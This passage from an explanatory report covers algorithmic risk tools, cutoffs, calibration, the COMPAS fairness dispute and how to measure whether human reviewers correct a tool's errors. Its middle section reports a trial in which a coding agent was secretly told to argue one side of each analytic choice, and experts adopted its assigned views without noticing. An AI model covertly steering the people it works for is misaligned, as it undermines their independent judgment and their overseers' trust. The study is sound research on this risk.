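If the court in the example moves from A to B because B treats groups more evenly, defendants 61 to 80 go from a right prediction to a wrong one. One of them could complain that the court chose the model for its effect on groups and that this harmed them. The best reply is that nobody was entitled to model A, which was no more accurate and which the builder might never have found. This reply is convincing when the two models are equally accurate, but it weakens as the tolerance grows, because the builder is then giving up some people's correct predictions to narrow the gap between groups.

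Even a successful search usually leaves several acceptable models, so some results will still be arbitrary. Other researchers have proposed averaging the models or choosing between them at random, but Singh and Castillo object that averages are harder to explain and that people tend to dislike lotteries. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, which they found effective. This gives the prisoner the benefit of the doubt, but in the two-model example, all 40 disputed defendants would count as low-risk, including any whom the police later arrest. That matters for RisCanvi because the audit found that it already missed many people who went on to reoffend.

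### Whether human readers pass the difference on

Arbitrary differences between scores would matter less if the people reading them reached the same decision anyway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a highly selective US university. Giving some applicants deliberately worse scores would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models they considered equally defensible and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

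Both models used the same features and method to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. One was trained on data from the 2020–21 admissions cycle, and the other on data from that cycle and the previous one. They scored 86.9 and 87.8 on earlier applications, on a standard scale of accuracy where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 alongside each application and did not know which model had produced it.

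The experiment covered 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the applicants (73.2%), and their scores differed most for those in the middle of the range. Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, and it was absent among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

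Lee and colleagues conclude that the results rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, so an extra percentage point would improve such an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large influence than against a modest one.

It also can't show why the scores had so little effect. The officers may have used the scores but sensibly ignored small differences, or may have hardly looked at them. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but this would happen even if nobody read the scores, because the models were predicting the officers' own decisions. An officer who ignores the score avoids its arbitrary variation but also loses any useful information it contains.

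The setting made it easy for staff to judge applicants independently of the score. They were experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university described the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. The experiment did not test what happens when people must justify every departure from an algorithm's recommendation, as a caseworker might have to.

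### How much human analysts differ

The model is only one of the choices an analyst makes, and analysts given the same data choose differently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in their estimates.

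The spread in results was visible only because 29 teams made their choices separately. Anyone who had hired just one of them would have received one number, perhaps with a margin of error, and no sign that another competent team would have reached a different one.

### An agent with an assigned opinion

Some analysts now share these choices with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs the analysis. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in early 2026 used one more than once a week. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had recruited them for a study that offered free access, so they may have been keener on agents than most. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions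 that matter.

In October 2026 the company published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of that assumption by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board was looking for a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%.

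The participants had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms | Changes in productivity over time |
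| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

Choices like these can decide the result. Suppose 90 small farms gain 1% from the service, while 10 large farms, which together grow half of the cooperative's crops, gain 8%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 1.7% and the service falls short. If farms are weighted by production, the gain is 4.5% and it passes. A board could reasonably care about either the average member's gain or the gain in the cooperative's total output.

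A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision. Hidden instructions required it to make an honest case for that option, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, reports that nobody suspected the agent's opinions had been assigned.

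On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would mean that it had no influence. Many had probably not formed a view. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already picked a side and the agent disagreed, they still switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

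The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured an option there, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the agent's assigned positions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this holds up, an agent can largely determine a conclusion without arguing for it, because the conclusion follows from the earlier steps. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and the difference between 82% and 61% is about ten of the 50 participants.

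The participants' own accounts reflected little of this. Most remembered their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

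The 86% figure comes from a single task with invented data, in which the researchers had told the agent to take sides, so it does not measure how often experts generally defer to AI. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. These limitations do not provide another explanation for the main result, because the coin flips were random and the effect was very large. But the study does not show how strongly the same people would follow an agent on a subject they knew well, or an agent that did not take sides.

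The admissions officers were doing a familiar job and saw only a number, whereas these analysts were in an unfamiliar field with an agent that gave reasons and worked with them at every step. Either difference could explain why the officers were hard to sway and the analysts easy, and neither study varied either factor.

### Whether persuasion is a fault

Most research on reliance assumes that each decision has a right answer, so that researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice or reject good advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately chose decisions without one, so they could not calculate a correction rate. Their trial measures influence instead. The same group of experts would have produced different analyses if the coins had landed differently. The trial does not show automation bias as defined earlier, because no available information should have led the participants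 to the other option.

One can reasonably argue that nothing went wrong. The agent was honest and its arguments were sound, and people who have no opinion on a technical question often adopt the view of a colleague who does. KIberblick compares the effect to anchoring, the tendency of people in a meeting to stay close to the first number anyone mentions. The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. Differences between the people in the two groups may explain some of that gap, but it is very large.

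This defence works for any single decision in the trial, but it leaves out how the agent persuaded people. It did so by "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Someone who weighs both sides can end up choosing either option, but the choice should not depend so heavily on a coin flip. Participants could have asked for the opposing case but often didn't.

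Relying on an agent can also mislead the people who use the analysis. A board that receives a signed recommendation assumes that an expert considered the alternatives, and it may treat a second expert's agreement as confirmation. If both experts used the same agent, the second opinion may add very little. Without an assigned position, the agent in the trial picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If twenty-nine teams had used it, they might have agreed closely about the red cards, and readers would have taken their agreement for certainty.

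Some of the variation between human analysts is noise, and an agent that removed it would make results more consistent. But consistency doesn't make the chosen option more correct, and it hides how much the results depend on the choice. Which agent an organisation buys can also matter. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh et al. (2026) ran two agents 20 times each on a social science question, using default instructions. Claude Code fitted an average of about 55 statistical models per run, and Codex about 18.

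### What a builder should record

A finished analysis rarely shows the options its authors rejected, so they need to record those options as they work. For each choice that could reasonably have gone another way, a useful record gives the options considered, who or what proposed each one, and the results under the alternatives. For the hospital software described earlier, the entry for the label would list total cost, avoidable cost and number of chronic conditions. It would note that the manufacturer chose total cost and outside researchers suggested the other two. It would also show how much the share of Black patients in the top-scoring group rose under each alternative. A hospital that had seen this entry could have questioned the choice before buying the software.

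In the entry for the choice of model, the builder would state how many competing models they tried and how many people's results would change under those models. Experiments in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggest that a fairly small set of models gives a good estimate, provided that the builder varies both the training data and the models' settings. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose results depend on the choice of model should be able to contest those results, and that an agency might ignore the predictions for these people altogether. At a minimum, the builder could mark such cases for the reviewer. A judge who knows that equally good models give different predictions for a defendant has a specific reason to give the score less weight.

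The entry on who proposed each option should come from the agent's log, because 85% of the participants in Anthropic's trial left the agent out of their explanations. KIberblick suggests that analysts also note which way they lean before they consult the agent, and then ask it for the best opposing argument. With both notes on file, a colleague can see whether the analyst changed their mind and what changed it.

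Before signing an analysis, Turner would want to explain how its conclusions might change under other choices. The trial's four analytical decisions, with two options each, allow 16 versions of the analysis, and a coding agent can run them all. If 15 of them support extending the advisory service, the board can stop worrying about how to weight the farms. If they split evenly, the board needs to decide whether it cares more about the average member or the total harvest. Ten such decisions would make 1,024 versions, so on larger projects someone has to choose which alternatives are worth running, and should record that choice too.

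## Setting cutoffs and saying what a score means

A model gives each person a score, and someone then has to decide which scores lead to action. A court could detain every defendant with at least a 20% chance of a new arrest, or only those with at least a 60% chance. The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so better data can't settle the choice.

### Deriving a cutoff from the costs of error

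Suppose a judge has to release or detain a defendant whose probability of a new arrest is *p*. Call the cost of a false negative (here, a release followed by a new arrest) C_FN, and the cost of a false positive (a needless detention) C_FP. The expected cost of release is *p* × C_FN, and the expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Detention is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

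If a wrongful release counts four times as much as a wrongful detention, the cutoff for detention is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. The cutoff is 50% if the two errors count equally, and 80% if a wrongful detention counts four times as much. Three judges with these views could all agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of a new arrest, but only the first would order detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

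The formula also gives the tradeoff implied by an existing cutoff. A county that detains people whose risk is 10% or higher is acting as if one wrongful release were as bad as nine wrongful detentions, even if nobody there has discussed that tradeoff.

The formula slightly understates the harm of detention, because it counts no harm from jailing someone who would have been arrested again. That person can also lose a job or a home. If jailing anyone counts as 1 unit of harm and a new arrest counts as 4, the judge should compare 1 with 4*p*, and the cutoff rises from 20% to 25%. Courts also have options between jail and unconditional release, such as monthly check-ins, and each needs its own cutoff. The cutoff for check-ins should be lower than the one for jail, since a needless check-in does much less harm than a needless month in jail.

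### How counties turn PSA scores into recommendations

The first courts to use the PSA set their cutoffs in a Decision Making Framework. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, its grid used the charges as well as the scores, and each jurisdiction adapted it. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the framework as a fixed formula. It combined the PSA's three scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front.

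Different tolerances for risk lead to very different treatment of the same scores. In the City of New Orleans grid, a defendant with the top score of 6 on both scales goes to a detention hearing. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from Calaveras County's Superior Court and Probation Department, the same scores lead to release with phone check-ins and a monthly office visit.

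In 2018 Arnold Ventures replaced the framework with the Release Conditions Matrix, which applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tells counties to leave detention and cash bail out of the matrix. It also rejects "bump-ups", which automatically move people with serious charges to a stricter level, and advises against colouring boxes red or orange because those colours might alarm judges. These rules contain value judgments of their own, mostly in favour of release.

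The initiative also wants judges to treat the conditions in the grid as "presumptive", meaning a starting point, and objects to calling them "recommendations". The difference is slight in practice, because the judge still sees a default that local officials have agreed on. A county new to the PSA has to draw its grid before it knows how often local people with each score will succeed. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research suggests starting with the rates from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, then adjusting the grid as local results come in, so the county's first cutoffs rely on data about people elsewhere.

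### What a recommendation adds to a score

Most courts introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. Kentucky's judges had scores before they had recommendations. Pretrial officers added up points from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, and phoned a judge within 24 hours of each booking. A score of 0 to 5 points was "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". The judge heard the level but not the points, and decided within minutes. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

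Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 of these cases. Before the law, judges gave 32% of defendants bail without money. The new recommendation covered 90% of defendants. Recommending leniency only below 4 points, instead of below 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. Legislators asked for a much more lenient policy without changing the predictions.

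They got part of what they asked for, as lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But the law also made discussing the risk level compulsory, so some judges may have been reacting to information they had previously ignored.

To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below the 14-point cutoff with those just above it. Those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail before the law and 12.7 percentage points more likely afterwards. The 6.2-point difference is about 40% of the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14. Albright also estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other cases, the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. The estimate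 relies on less than three months of data from before the law, so it is not very precise.

A judge who already knew that a defendant was "moderate" learned nothing about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lowered the judge's liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Suppose this halves the weight of a wrongful release in the judge's formula, from 4 to 2. The judge's cutoff then rises from 20% to 1 / (1 + 2) = 33%, and the judge releases more defendants.

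The Kentucky results are good evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but weaker evidence that they do so because of liability. Judges may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the law now required, or found it quicker to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright offers anecdotes about blame, such as judges in New York saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

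*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the recommendation as a default. A decision-maker who departs from it and is wrong faces an extra penalty, such as an audit or public criticism. Suppose a wrongful detention counts as 1 for the judge and a wrongful release as 4. If releasing someone against a detention recommendation adds another 4, the cutoff falls from 20% to 1 / (1 + 4 + 4) = 11%. A judge who has heard the defendant speak and puts the risk at 15% would order release if there were no recommendation, but detention if the tool recommended it. The court then loses the judge's own knowledge of the case, which was the reason for having a judge. Telling judges to trust the tool less would not help, because this judge already disagrees with it.

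McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making the algorithm less likely to give the recommendation that carries a penalty when overridden, or adding a "don't know" output for cases where its prediction is uncertain. A tool could also withhold its score in borderline cases. Withholding the score discards information, so it helps only if that information is worth less than the judge's independent view. The paper's results are mathematical, and whether a real court would gain depends on how large the penalty is and how much its judges know.

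### A tool that stopped recommending release

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use software called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain an immigrant. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when the agency removed the release option. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security confirmed the change and said it brought the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement. Release on bond had already been removed as an option in 2015, The Intercept (2020) reported from government records.

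*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers followed its recommendations almost as often as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

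Hausman found that officers had overridden the software's release recommendations well over half the time but had virtually never overridden its detention recommendations. Unlike Kentucky's judges, who are independent, ICE officers answer to supervisors, so obedience to the agency may explain this better than trust in the tool. The agency also changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the new scores and the new recommendations.

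Whatever the mix of causes, ICE halved releases by editing its software. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes as openly as other policy changes. Otherwise, an officer who sees "detain" on the screen could mistake a general policy for an assessment of the person in the case.

### What a reader needs to know about a score

A score of 4 means very little until the reader knows which outcome it predicts, over what period, compared with whom, and whether it is a rank or a probability.

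A PSA score of 6 for failure to appear should not alarm a judge who is worried about crime, because it predicts missed court dates. According to the *PSA Scoring App*, the predictions cover the time a person spends on pretrial release. People in a county with slow courts are on release for longer, so they have more opportunity to miss a court date or be arrested.

This problem is harder for child protection workers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection tool, reproduces the screen that workers see. It includes a chart of how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years at each score. That likelihood is a poor guide to whether the child is in danger tonight. The most prominent number on the screen is the highest score among the children in a referral (17 for three siblings who score 15, 16 and 17), so larger families have more chances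 of getting a high number.

The comparison group matters because the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. People who score 6 for new arrests have a 70% chance of staying arrest-free in Boone County's grid, but a 47% chance in the grid from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department. A PSA score is a rank, and converting it to a probability requires records of what happened to similar people. The scores also aren't proportional to risk. In the Calaveras grid, the chance of missing court rises from 11% at a score of 1 to 35% at a score of 6, so people with a 6 are about three times as likely to miss court as people with a 1, though most of them still appear.

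Words such as "high risk" give even less information. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistency in risk tools, points out that a developer might apply the label to anyone with a probability between 50% and 99%. It also warns that ranks can mislead when the outcome is rare. If only 4.9% of defendants miss court, even the riskiest group may be very likely to attend.

### Ranking people and getting the probabilities right

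Most studies of these tools report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which measures how well a tool ranks people. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* explains that the AUC is the probability that someone who failed before trial would have had a higher risk classification than someone who succeeded. Suppose two released defendants with scores of 3 and 5 are arrested again, and three with scores of 1, 2 and 4 are not. Pairing each person who was arrested again with each person who was not gives six pairs. The person arrested again has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

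*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola, Duhart Clarke and Lowder, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. At those values, if you compare a defendant who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the tool ranks the two in the wrong order roughly three times in ten. Desmarais and colleagues judged this accuracy acceptable. It was generally similar across racial groups, although three comparisons found notably lower accuracy for defendants of colour.

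A tool can rank people well and still get every probability wrong. If a developer accidentally doubled all the probabilities, the order would stay the same and so would the AUC. Checking the tool's *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and the frequencies later observed, would expose the mistake. When a well-calibrated tool gives people a 10% risk of arrest, police later arrest about 10 in every 100 of them. The cutoff formula needs calibrated probabilities. A judge who applied a 20% cutoff to the faulty tool's scores would detain people whose real risk was 10%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report measures of calibration.

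Calibration isn't enough by itself either. A tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not help a judge tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

### How often a flag is right

The *base rate* is the share of people who have the outcome, and it strongly affects how much anyone should trust a flag. The table shows how a hypothetical tool would classify 1,000 people at three base rates. The tool has 70% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 70% of the people who will be arrested again, and 70% *specificity*, meaning it leaves 70% of the others unflagged.

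| Base rate | People later arrested | Of these, flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 3% | 30 | 21 | 291 | 7% |

The tool is the same in every row. As the outcome gets rarer, there are more people it can flag wrongly and fewer it can flag correctly.

The bottom row is close to the situation with violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that in most places police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. It also calculates how selective a flag must be at these rates, using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of other people flagged. The tool above has a ratio of 70 / 30 = 2.3. At a 3% base rate, the ratio would have to be about 32 for a flag to be right at least half the time. Published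 evidence puts current tools between about 2 and 6, and even at 6 a flag would be right only 16% of the time. Recalibrating a tool cannot raise the ratio, because it relabels the scores without changing who ranks above whom.

Pollanen borrows the 50% benchmark, as an analogy, from the legal standard of "more likely than not". Under the cutoff formula, a 50% cutoff means treating a wrongful release and a wrongful detention as equally bad. Someone who thinks a violent crime is 20 times as bad as a needless detention would have a cutoff of 1 / 21, or about 5%, and could accept a flag that is right 16% of the time. But they should be willing to say that they would jail about six people to prevent one violent arrest, which a court can avoid saying by relying on the words "high risk" on a form.

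### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received worse scores than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that calibration was a fairer test and that COMPAS passed it. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts both arguments, which accurately described the same data.

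The tool from the previous table shows how this can happen. Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and police later arrest 30% of Group A and 10% of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People later arrested | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 210 | 70 | 18 |
| Other people flagged | 210 | 270 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 21% | 50% |
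| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 82% |

In the first two columns the error rates are equal, which is what ProPublica wanted. But a flag is right half the time in Group A and a fifth of the time in Group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on Group B. Raising Group B's cutoff, as in the last column, makes the flags equally reliable. But then 30% of the harmless people in Group A get a flag, compared with 2% in Group B, the kind of gap ProPublica objected to.

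Adjusting the cutoffs again would not help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the reason to Chouldechova, who showed in 2017 that the quantities in the table are tied together. If *b* is the base rate and *v* is the share of flags that are right, then

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × sensitivity

For Group A this gives 0.3 / 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 = 30%, and for the last column 0.1 / 0.9 × 1 × 0.18 = 2%. When *v* is the same for two groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates can match only if the sensitivities differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says all three measures can match only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool separates people perfectly. Neither was true of COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.3% of white defendants reoffended, according to *The impossibility of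 "fairness"* (2017). COMPAS classified 58.8% of the Black defendants as high risk, more than reoffended, and 34.8% of the white defendants, fewer than reoffended.

Mathematics alone can't determine which kind of equality a court should want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the choice depends on how the score is used. When a flag leads to detention, equal false positive rates matter most, because each false positive is a person detained who would have done nothing wrong. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores. For a screening test that only triggers a second look, the priority may be to miss the same share of true cases in each group.

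This is a sensible starting point, but false positive rates are a strange thing to equalise, because a group's rate can fall without anyone being better off. If police arrested another 700 people from Group A who posed no risk, and the tool flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would halve, from 210 out of 700 to 210 out of 1,400. The only other change would be 700 needless arrests. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against this measure, also notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races, so anyone who demands equal rates by race has to explain whether the same applies to gender.

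A court could equalise the error rates by using a separate cutoff for each group. By the earlier formula, the court would then be giving wrongful detention a different relative weight depending on the defendant's group, which would be hard to defend to a defendant whose group gets the lower weight.

Northpointe's test also has a serious weakness, which is that a tool can pass it while calibrated to a bad label, such as costs in the hospital software or arrests in the courts. Pollanen adds that heavy policing can make flags less reliable even when two groups are equally violent, because more of the harmless people in the heavily policed group have records that trigger a flag.

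Calibration is the better minimum requirement for a score that a judge will read, because without it the judge can't apply any cutoff consistently. But a calibrated tool can still be unfair, and large gaps in false positive rates are a good reason to check the label and the policing that produced it.

### "High risk" or a percentage

Many tools give the reader a label instead of a number. *Forks Over Knives* mentions the argument that labels could make judges more consistent, since they might interpret raw probabilities differently. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) found that people also interpret the labels very differently. They gave 309 judges, probation officers and other court staff a description of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, varied the risk label, and asked how likely he was to commit another crime within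 a year.

The average estimates were 17% for "low", 37% for "moderate", 51% for "high" and 53% for "very high". Individual answers ranged from 0% to 50% for a low-risk youth and from 0% to 90% for a high-risk one. People who gave higher estimates were somewhat more likely to favour sending the youth to a residential facility, but the label had no direct effect on that choice. Only 33 participants said their local tool reported a percentage, and 18 of those worked in states where no such figures existed.

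Labels can also make people seem more dangerous. In *Risk assessment communication difficulties* (Krauss, Cook and Klapatch, 2018), mock jurors heard expert evidence that a sex offender posed one of four levels of risk, then decided whether to commit the offender to custody. Jurors who heard the risk as a label were more likely to commit at the higher levels, but those who heard it as a number were not. Jurors generally overestimated the risk, especially when they heard a high-risk label. In *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, participants also rated a high-scoring offender as riskier than a low-scoring one when they read a label, but not when they read a reoffending rate.

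People responded to the labels, but they were responding to an exaggerated idea of the risk, so their response doesn't show that labels work better. People who saw numbers ignored the difference between a low and a high rate, so they gained nothing from the numbers being accurate.

Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less to professionals. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, summarise earlier findings that "1 in 10" sounds riskier than "10 percent", and that "26 percent likely to be violent" leads to more commitments than "74 percent likely to be nonviolent". *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias* tested such variations on 246 people who work in pretrial courts and found that neither made an overall difference to release recommendations. Rodriguez showed 298 judges, pretrial officers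 and lawyers either one probability or a range beside the risk level, and which one they saw did not change how they judged the risk. Both studies compared one way of giving numbers with another, so they don't show that labels have no effect on professionals.

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that risk labels can affect bail decisions even when the recommendation is the same. After the state's 2011 law, defendants with 5 points and those with 6 had the same recommendation, but officers described the first group as "low" risk and the second as "moderate". Albright estimates that the "low" label made lenient bail about 10 percentage points more likely for defendants near that cutoff.

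Pollanen wants reports used in detention decisions to state their uncertainty in plain language. For the sample defendant, the report could give the Boone County arrest rate, about 13 in every 100 people with the same score. A judge could compare that rate with a cutoff, which a judge can't do with the word "moderate".

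## Testing whether reviewers correct errors

In the Dane County trial, the court withheld the PSA's recommendation from the judge in a random half of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge received it and 69.9% of the time when it was withheld, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues. Only the difference of 5.6 percentage points is evidence that the judge was responding to the recommendation, because a judge and a points table will often agree when the case is easy.

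A high rate of agreement with a tool doesn't show that a reviewer has good judgment. Suppose the tool is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the reviewer agrees with it 800 times. If the 200 overrides all correct the tool's errors, every final decision is right. If they all reverse its right answers, only 600 final decisions are right. An 80% agreement rate is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 60% to 100%.

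### Corrections and spoiled answers

A better test separates the cases the tool got wrong from those it got right. The *correction rate* is the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that reviewers override. *Override precision* is the share of overrides that replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision. The *net change in accuracy* is the number of errors reviewers correct minus the number they introduce, divided by the number of cases.

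The table compares two invented reviewers who use the same tool, which is right in 800 of 1,000 cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 150 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 35 |
| Right answers spoiled | 90 | 15 |
| Correction rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | 35 / 200 = 17.5% |
| Override precision | 60 / 150 = 40% | 35 / 50 = 70% |
| Net change in accuracy | −3 points | +2 points |
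| Final accuracy | 77% | 82% |

Reviewer A corrects more errors, but the agency would make more right decisions if A approved everything without reading it. Each correction adds one right decision and each override of a right answer removes one, so overriding raises accuracy only when override precision (the share of overrides that correct an error) is above 50%.

Signal detection theory helps to explain the difference. It separates *detection sensitivity*, how well someone tells a signal from noise, from the *response criterion*, how readily they report one (*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, 2023). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. Here the signal is an error by the tool. A overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations and 11% of the right ones, while B overrides 17.5% and 2%. A overrides more readily,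 but B is better at distinguishing wrong recommendations from right ones. Training that only urges staff to challenge the computer more often could make B more like A.

Reviewers also find it harder to improve results by overriding a tool as the tool becomes more accurate. If B reviewed a tool that is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and kept the same habits, B would correct about 9 errors and change about 18 right answers to wrong ones.

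The correction rate still matters, because B leaves 165 of the 200 errors uncorrected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. B meets that definition, but someone whose case gets a wrong recommendation has less than a one in five chance that B will correct it. An agency that presents human review as a protection for individuals should also publish the correction rate.

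A low correction rate doesn't prove automation bias, since B might have made the same mistakes alone. Laboratory researchers check this by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how often people in that position keep their answer. Suppose B's first answer was right in 50 of the 200 cases that the tool got wrong, and B kept 35 of those answers (70%) and abandoned 15. Of the 165 errors left uncorrected, B made 15 by deferring to the tool and would have made the other 150 without it.

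These figures all weight every error equally. The cutoff formula from the previous section also gives the precision an override needs when the weights differ. If a wrongful release counts four times as much as a wrongful detention, overriding a release recommendation to detain someone is worthwhile when precision is above 20%, while overriding a detention recommendation to release someone is worthwhile only when it is above 80%. With these weights, A could do better than B if most of A's corrections prevented wrongful releases.

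These measures also can't show whether a single override was sensible. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that an outcome usually depends partly on chance, so a good decision can turn out badly. A small number of overrides is also unreliable evidence. A reviewer who overrode by flipping a coin would have a 17% chance of being right at least seven times out of ten, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of being right at least 35 times out of 50, as B was.

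### Outcomes that nobody observes

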